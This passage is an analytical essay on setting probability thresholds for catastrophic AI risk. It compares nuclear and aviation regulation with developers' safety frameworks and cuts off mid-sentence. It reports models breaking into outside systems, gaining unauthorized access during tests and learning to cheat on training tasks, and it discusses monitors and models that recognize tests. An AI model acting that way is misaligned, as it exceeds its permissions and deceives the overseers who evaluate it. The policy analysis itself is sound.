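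Outsiders have trouble checking the models too. The NRC has restricted public access to its models of individual plants since the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they could help a saboteur. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant owners' own calculations left out the danger from spent fuel and that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations. Developers would have a similar reason to keep parts of an AI risk model secret, particularly those about biological weapons.

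### One in a billion per flight-hour

Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators didn't want new designs to be worse than that. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

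The accident rate came from experience, but the figure of 100 conditions was a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, ten times the intended rate. The limit also applies only to conditions that someone has listed.

Testing can't confirm such a low rate, because even 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate only 90 million hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts they can test. Three computers that each fail once in 1,000 hours have a one in a billion chance of all failing in the same hour, if the failures are independent. The same calculation would apply to three AI models that checked each other's work only if their failures were also independent.

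For less severe failures, the limits are looser. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the bands.

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion |
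| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion |

Before engineers calculate anything, someone has to decide how bad a failure would be. That decision can change the failure's permitted probability by a factor of 10,000.

### The 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On each flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

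Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and counteract it with a procedure they already knew. It therefore rated the failure as major in normal flight. A catastrophic rating would have required the failure to be far less likely. It would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the disaster, because aviation rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

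Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor misleads MCAS once in a million flight-hours. If one crew in 1,000 fails to recover, the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour, which is the limit for a catastrophe. If half of all crews fail, the chance is one in 2 million per hour, or 500 times the limit. Tests of the sensor and the software would give the same results in both cases.

The crews in the two crashes faced several alarms at once, which Boeing had not adequately allowed for in its assumptions. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

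After that crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. No rule forced the FAA to ground the aircraft, and it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In the meantime it relied on a reminder to pilots about the procedure, which repeated its earlier optimistic assumption about pilots. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

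The dispute at Fort Calhoun was also about how people would behave in an emergency, and the NRC refused to give the owner credit for a response that nobody had demonstrated. Similarly, if an AI developer argues that its staff would notice a misbehaving model and stop it in time, a risk assessor could ask for a demonstration in an unannounced exercise and, without a successful one, assume that the staff would fail.

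### How far the analogy with AI goes

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with nuclear and aviation industry representatives to discuss thresholds. The OECD's summary of the workshop has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants warned that the risks of frontier AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems are new, change constantly, have few past incidents to learn from, and can be used for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

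The history partly supports the reply. A British official, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical safety criterion for reactors in 1967. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC, no method for calculating such a figure existed until the 1975 study. When the NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical goals in 1979, it acknowledged that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision.

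But the NRC waited much longer to let a calculated probability trigger a response. Its grading system began 33 years after Farmer's proposal, when US reactors had run for about 2,500 reactor-years. In 1990, the commissioners still thought the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good argument for stating a risk limit for AI now and using it to judge other rules, but a weak one for making the limit binding now. However, AI developers may not have 33 years to improve their estimates.

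*Operating history.* Time alone might not give AI developers the operating history they need to estimate risk. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so its record from the 1990s is evidence about its risk today. A frontier AI developer replaces its best model every few months, and the new model can do things the old one couldn't, so a million safe hours with one model are only weak evidence about its successor. The software and chips for running agents change more slowly, and a developer could keep useful failure records for monitoring systems, access controls and other safeguards that it carries over from one model to the next.

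Reactor engineers know that fuel melts without cooling, so they can work backward to everything that might interrupt the cooling, although Fukushima shows that they can still misjudge the size of a known danger. AI assessors don't have a similar list of failure modes. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They also report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. An increase in core damage frequency has a clear meaning for every reactor, but no single intermediate event could be used the same way for all AI catastrophes. A model copying itself to outside computers might be a useful event to track for loss of control, but it would be irrelevant to the risk that a terrorist asks the model for help with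 a pathogen.

*Independent regulators.* The NRC chooses the grade using its own inspectors and plant models, and owners have to let the inspectors in. AI developers mostly assess their own models, and outside reviewers such as METR have needed their permission. Even an established regulator can come under pressure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". In March 2026, the commissioners approved changes that, combined with others made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports a drop from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

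The NRC justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance over 25 years, which is a reasonable use of a long record. The numerical limits for White, Yellow and Red findings haven't changed. But the NRC can grade only the faults it knows about, and it learned about the sandbags at Fort Calhoun because inspectors had time to ask for a demonstration. Fewer inspections could therefore reduce the number of serious findings even if no plant became safer. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports faster licensing, warns that the government must be careful not to damage public confidence in the NRC's independence. An AI regulator could similarly weaken a trigger by keeping the 1% limit but reducing the testing behind the estimate.

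*Adaptive adversaries.* Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest defense. If a developer blocks one way of getting dangerous help from a model, attackers try others, so the success rate of past attacks is a poor guide to whether the next one will succeed. A misaligned model that could recognize tests would pose the same problem. Nuclear and aviation regulators have never fully included deliberate attacks in their probability estimates. The one in a billion limit covers failures of aircraft systems, and hijackings fall under separate security rules. When the NRC's advisers drafted trial goals in 1980, they named sabotage as one reason nobody could confidently demonstrate a core-melt frequency far below 1 in 10,000.

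The NRC now has separate procedures for grading security faults, including one for exercises in which a mock attack force tries to get past a plant's guards. The exercise shows whether the guards can stop a capable, determined attacker, but it doesn't produce an annual probability of sabotage. A failure gives the plant's owner something specific to fix.

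## What developers and regulators do when estimated risk rises

An AI developer can raise its own risk rating without having to do anything differently, whereas a nuclear plant's owner knows roughly what will happen after the NRC grades a fault Yellow. Anthropic's safety policy and its public list of safety goals contain no rule requiring it to move staff or computing power when a rating changes. Neither do the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025, nor does California's SB 53. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, with a general duty to provide resources that suit the risk. A stricter rule may exist elsewhere, since Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks, and New York has its own law.

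### Anthropic's three ratings

Anthropic's estimate is the easiest to follow over time. In February 2026, the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors made the model dangerous, but it considered the same standard of work inadequate for more capable models. It concluded that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. The Next Web reported that the rating had risen to "low" by August.

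A trigger tied to these labels would have missed the April change, even though Anthropic saw a need for faster work that month. If "very low" covers anything under 0.1% a year, for example, the risk could more than quadruple, from 0.02% to 0.09%, without changing the label.

In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company had no plans to release its internal Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The decision not to release Model 2 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was responding to the higher rating.

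### What moved, and why

Anthropic reassigned staff during 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published two weeks after the August rating, gives the fullest account. The table combines it with the update log of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic lists its non-binding safety goals.

| When | What Anthropic did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was learning to cheat on its tasks |
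| April | Moved about 150 product engineers, and some researchers, mainly to security and safeguards | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defenses |
| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
| May | Postponed experimental security projects to speed up basic hardening | Greater safety benefit |
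| August | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Models had gained unauthorized access to real systems |
| October | Retired its alignment goal | Reconsidering which goals work best |

Anthropic attributes the April reassignment to Mythos Preview's appeal to well-resourced attackers, the growing number of agents inside the company, and the pace at which it was adding infrastructure. None of these reasons is a risk rating. But the reassignment began at about the time Anthropic published a risk rating of "higher than for previous models", and Mythos Preview prompted both, so the same worries may have influenced them.

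Product teams stopped developing most new features, and security took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The effect of this reassignment on the safety share depends on whether security work counts as safety research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and moves 150 product engineers into security. The safety share stays at 10% if security work doesn't count, but rises to about 22% (250 of 1,150) if it does, even though capabilities research hasn't lost anyone. The researchers who left model training would make a clearer difference, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. It also gives no figure for computing power, so outsiders can't tell whether it reassigned chips too.

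Anthropic required each team to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. In late July the company discovered that its models had broken into outside systems during tests run by other organizations. It acknowledges that the spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The work assigned to the teams therefore hadn't covered every serious danger.

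The pauses after those incidents were narrower than some headlines suggested. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic itself mentions pausing only higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face.

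OpenAI then introduced monitoring tools that do qualify as a trigger, because the signal, deadline and response are all fixed in advance. The tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. This rule doesn't require a probability of catastrophe because it responds to something a model has just done. It therefore can't help before a danger produces visible behavior, when safety research would be most useful.

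Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's October change looks odd because the company had judged in August that misalignment had become riskier. The change left it with dated public goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment. The explanation is partly reassuring. Anthropic had completed much of the old goal, and it stopped one routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But it had also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. Retiring the goal doesn't show that fewer people work on alignment, though it does leave outsiders with one less way to check.

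In October the company also warned prospective investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause is a stronger response than any in the table. He based it on whether safety and security work was keeping pace with model development, which a company can observe more easily than the probability of a catastrophe.

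### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. Version 3.4 of the policy, adopted in July 2026, still requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risk and to get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk.

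If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that doing so would add little to that risk, it has further duties. In its report, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A higher rating can therefore lead to more disclosure and more signatures. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but nothing defines "sufficient" or makes it depend on the rating.

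Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in certain cases, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Models also qualify if AI progresses as much in one year as it normally would in two, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve training ninefold in a year, they would have to improve it 81-fold that year.

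The promise of delay then depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

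Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic isn't in the lead and four other companies are about to build highly capable models, but only three of them have excellent safeguards. Anthropic can't show that all four are careful, so it hasn't promised to delay. The danger would probably be greatest in a race like this. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it has always been free to choose one.

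The July revision also narrowed the conditions for crossing the threshold. Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI tools dramatically speed up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that progress could then be expected to continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, but it means that agents could be doing most of a company's research without the promise of delay ever applying. Anthropic's roadmap considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

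Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He still wants companies to honor a threshold when they think it shouldn't count, because a commitment does little if companies abandon it in every awkward case.

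Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, then revised it four times between April and July. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

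### Losing the promise to pause

Williams and Freund think that dropping the old policy's promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts criticism and perhaps regulation. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. A pause would also have been a costly, and therefore credible, sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to cooperate.

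This troubled them less than it might have, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. The second policy also widened the exception for reckless competitors. Looser restrictions had been allowed only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, but were now allowed whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

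Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic for letting people believe that its promise was firmer than it was, which gives those people less reason to believe the next one. They warn that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own without copying its new reports. And they argue that if competition prevents a company from acting alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They made this argument months before Amodei's essays on slowing AI development.

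Williams and Freund also see gains. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones where the cost is comparable. Its Risk Reports cover some models that the public can't use and explain why the company went ahead. No other frontier company was doing this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact.

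The public now gets a regular risk rating, which the old policy didn't provide. Because less depends on the rating, Anthropic has less reason to skew it, but it is also less useful as a trigger for action.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so the safeguards must be in place during development. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out what those safeguards are.

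According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. That decision didn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. A rule that slows a release until dangerous capabilities are ruled out puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a 1% trigger takes effect only after someone has shown that the risk is above 1%.

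The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capabilities. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protections. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. The framework doesn't define "acceptably low" as a probability.

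### Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must estimate both the probability and the severity of each large-scale risk, though they may give the estimate in words. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers they have set themselves. These tiers must refer to capabilities and can also include risk estimates. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, or withholding it.

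Two less prominent parts of the code are closer to what a shift of research effort would require. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, for example as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This requirement is forward-looking, as a rule for directing research should be. Developers' management must also oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money and computing power, given the level of risk, to the people responsible for managing these risks.

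This last duty links resources to risk only loosely. The people it covers may be monitoring systems or auditing safeguards rather than doing safety research. "Appropriate" isn't quantified, so a developer could respond to a doubled risk estimate by hiring two people and say it had complied. Still, the duty gives a regulator grounds to ask how staffing and compute changed after a rating rose. Anthropic's published account covers only part of this.

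California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what protections they apply, and how they review those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" but doesn't set a minimum probability.

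SB 53 could nevertheless make a trigger enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the invented developer's framework said it would raise its safety share to 40% when the estimated risk passed 1%, and it then didn't, the state could fine it. The developer could avoid the fine by changing its framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification. A $1 million fine would also be trivial compared with the $900 million per quarter that the shift was assumed to cost. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be covered.

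| Rule | Asks for a probability? | What calls for action | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No | Capabilities, and in some cases competitors' conduct | Safeguards, disclosure, sometimes delay |
| OpenAI's framework | No | High or Critical capability | Safeguards, or a halt to development |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Critical capability level | Protections and a safety case |
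| EU code | Yes, but words are enough | A risk judged unacceptable | Safeguards, restriction or withholding |
| SB 53 | No | Thresholds the developer chooses, and incidents | Reports, and compliance with its own framework |

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His argument also counts against relying on the safety share alone, since the invented developer's capabilities research recovered all its lost chips in about three and a half months as total computing power grew.

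*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation for frontier developers that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that the danger depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

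A power to block training would resemble the NRC's power to shut down a reactor, which depends on officials' judgment about whether the owner can protect the public. Officials could consider a risk estimate as evidence without treating any one figure as decisive. The waiting period would work more like a capability threshold, because someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger". If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by 26% in 60 days and by 41% in 90, so the wait is short but not negligible. The wait could also temporarily change the safety share if lawmakers let the new model do safety research from the first day but capabilities research only after the wait ends.

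Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The worry has some basis. If a mandatory assessment cost $20 million, it would take 4% of a year's revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% from one earning $20 billion. Evaluators might also come to treat the largest company's methods as the standard for everyone.

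The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest new model, and Anthropic has often been that company. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers from the expensive duties, as California did with some of the duties in SB 53. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide what counts as risky training, though it doesn't show that his proposals are wrong.

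## Choosing the threshold and the rule for acting on it

Neither the rules in force nor Amodei's proposals set a probability of catastrophe at which research must shift toward safety. The 1% in the examples so far was invented. A developer or regulator could instead work out a threshold from the losses the shift would cause and the harm it would prevent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a shift of research costs C, a catastrophe costs L, and the shift removes a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the shift saves p × r × L on average. It is worth making when that is more than C, which means when

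p > C/(rL).

If C is 1, L is 10,000 and r is 10%, the break-even probability is 1/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. The probability has to cover the period that the shift protects. If a year of extra research makes the next five years safer, the probability in the formula should be the five-year risk.

The break-even level also depends on whose losses count. A company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth 1,000 times what the shift costs, its break-even level is 1%, ten times society's. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues think regulators have better incentives than companies when choosing the level.

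A full stop to capabilities research costs more than a shift, so it usually needs a higher probability to justify it. Suppose a stop costs 20 and removes half of the risk. Compared with doing nothing, it breaks even at a probability of 20/(0.5 × 10,000), or 0.4%. But the developer could shift instead, and a stop costs 19 more than a shift and removes an extra 40% of the risk. A stop is therefore better than a shift only above 19/(0.4 × 10,000), or 0.475%. The developer should do neither below 0.1%, shift between 0.1% and 0.475%, and stop above 0.475%.

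A stop can break even at a lower probability of catastrophe than a shift if it costs less per unit of risk removed. In the earlier example, a stop cost $5 billion a quarter and a shift $900 million. If the shift removes 10% of the risk, the stop would have to remove more than 56% to break even at a lower probability. A single developer's stop is unlikely to remove that much while its competitors carry on, and the $5 billion leaves out what the public loses if useful AI arrives later.

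The same reasoning applies to each part of a shift. If the first third of the shift provides 60% of the benefit, that third breaks even at about 0.06% and the rest at about 0.17%. A rule with several steps, like the NRC's colors, can therefore do better than a single large shift.

### When nobody knows how much the shift would help

The fraction r is probably the least certain number in the formula. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the break-even level is still 0.1%, because the expected saving depends only on the average of r, which is 10%. A 50% chance that the extra work achieves nothing would halve that average and double the break-even level to 0.2%.

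The case is harder when r is low where the risk is high, because multiplying the average risk by the average r then overstates the benefit of the shift. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 0.2% and the shift removes 19% of it, and if it is hard, the risk is 1.8% and the shift removes 1% of it. The shift lowers the risk by 0.028 percentage points on average, but multiplying the average risk of 1% by the average r of 10% gives 0.1 points. Using the correct figure raises the break-even level from 0.1% to about 0.36%. This is another reason for assessors to give a separate figure for each safety share instead of multiplying two averages.

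### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The best-known economic work on this question is by Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and can give up part of their income until then to reduce it. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies roughly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

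In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimal share to 8.3%, and counting one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. The optimal share was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those in which the risk was small or hard to reduce.

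Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of expected lives, which is the break-even test again. With Jones's other baseline values, the first dollar falls short of that when the risk is below about 0.24%.

A simple check contradicts the large percentages, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the model appears to include the effect of all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including the whole cost raises the break-even risk to about 2.4%, and the best level of spending in the baseline case is then zero.

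Jones's simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the model, is that if a life is worth $10 million, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per person, to remove a 1% risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future.

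That willingness to pay justifies actual spending only if the money reduces the risk enough. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. If it removed 0.1%, which is conceivable for a neglected research problem, the break-even risk for the United States would be about 0.03%. Nobody has measured how much risk the first $1 billion would remove, and the two guesses give break-even risks that differ by a factor of about 80.

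The problem is worse for a single developer. At $10 million a life, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people costs nearly 9 million times as much as a three-month shift costing $900 million. If the shift removed 10% of the world's risk from AI, it would be worth making at a probability of about one in 900,000, but one company can't plausibly remove that much risk in three months. If it removed 0.01%, the break-even probability would be about 0.11%, or one in 900.

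Jones thinks competition is part of the reason companies spend too little on safety. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he compares the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would lower C for each company, since a developer loses less ground when its competitors pay too.

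### Five experts and three answers

A threshold is of little use until the rule also includes a method for combining several people's estimates. Suppose the threshold is 2% and five experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 25%.

| Method | Combined estimate | Does a 2% trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | No |
| Mean | 6.3% | Yes |

To get the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. This method is also called logarithmic pooling.

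The methods differ in which experts most influence the result. The expert who said 25% contributes 5 of the mean's 6.3 percentage points. In a panel of five, anyone who says 10% or more can set off a 2% trigger alone, even if the other four say zero. The geometric mean gives similar influence to people with very low estimates. If the expert at 0.1% had said 0.0001%, the mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.4%. A developer that could place one friendly expert on the panel would prefer the geometric mean.

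*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this sensitivity as a strength, because an expert who gives a very low probability may have good evidence for it. It adds that logarithmic pooling has typically beaten averaging on real forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, favors averaging because decisions depend on probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the chance that the first is right matters much more than how far below 1% the second goes.

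*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that each method of combining experts' estimates is correct for a particular way of producing them. The mean is correct if one of several accounts of the world is true and nobody knows which, provided each account is weighted by its probability. If the experts started from the same probability and then gathered independent evidence, the analyst should multiply their odds and correct for the shared starting point. The geometric mean is correct if, for example, the experts all saw the same evidence or all exaggerate by the same factor.

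They tested the methods on simulated bets. When the mean was correct, a bettor who used it gained steadily, and one who multiplied the odds lost money. When multiplying was correct, a bettor who used the mean still made money, but with a 21% lower growth rate. They also found that several methods always agree on whether a probability is above 50%, so a test that checks only that would miss the differences between them. A threshold for acting on catastrophic risk is near 1%, where the methods often disagree.

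Multiplying the odds is too unreliable to use for AI risk, because the result depends heavily on the probabilities the experts started from, which nobody knows. If all five had started from 1%, the combined estimate would be 7.9%. If they had started from 5%, it would be 0.01%. The method also assumes that the experts have independent evidence, which they don't if they read the same papers.

The geometric mean can also understate the total risk when a panel estimates several dangers separately. Suppose one expert gives 0.1% for a pandemic and 3% for loss of control, and another gives the reverse. If the two dangers can't both happen, the experts agree that the total is 3.1%. But the geometric mean is about 0.55% for each danger, which adds up to 1.1%, so a 2% trigger wouldn't fire. The arithmetic mean gives 3.1% whether the analyst adds or averages first.

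The mean has a different inconsistency. Suppose a serious incident should double the odds each expert assigns to catastrophe. If the experts update their own estimates, the mean rises from 6.3% to 10.5%, but if the analyst updates the mean directly, it rises to 11.9%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems.

When nobody can tell which expert is right, the mean is the natural choice for a decision based on expected costs, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The evidence in favor of the geometric mean comes from questions that forecasters could score, so it is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The developer can limit one alarmed expert's influence by also calculating the mean without the highest estimate. Here that is 1.65%, so whether the mean reaches the 2% trigger depends on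 one expert. The choice of method matters much less when the trigger is low. At the break-even level of 0.1%, the developer would shift under all three methods, and also if it used the mean of the three lowest estimates.

### Noisy estimates

Even a good panel's estimates will vary from quarter to quarter. Suppose an error-free estimate would be 0.7%, but each quarterly report has a 20% chance of coming out above 1% by accident. Over two years, there is an 83% chance that at least one report will exceed a 1% threshold. If the rule requires two consecutive reports above 1%, the chance of acting on it falls to 22%.

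Requiring a sustained crossing delays the response. If the risk rises to 1.5%, and each quarterly report then has an 80% chance of estimating it above 1%, a rule that needs one such report takes 1.25 quarters to respond on average. A rule that needs two in a row takes 2.8 quarters, almost five months longer. Requiring a sustained crossing also helps only with errors that change from one report to the next. If the assessors have overlooked a danger, they will probably overlook it again next quarter.

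When the risk is far above the break-even level, waiting loses much more than acting too early. If the break-even level is 0.1% and the risk is 1.5%, a shift saves 15 times what it gives up. Waiting a quarter then loses 14 times as much as a quarter-long shift would waste if it turned out to be useless. Near the break-even level, the choice hardly matters, because a shift saves about as much as it gives up. A developer should therefore start quickly when an estimate is far above that level, and ask for a second report only when the estimate is close to it.

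The stronger reason for patience is that switching back and forth has its own cost. Teams abandon half-finished experiments, and people have to learn new problems. Suppose each switch costs K, and the developer expects the risk to rise above the level again after t years. Returning to the ordinary safety share saves C − prL a year in the meantime, where p is the annual risk at the ordinary share and C the annual cost of the shift. But it requires two switches, one now and one later, so it is worthwhile only if

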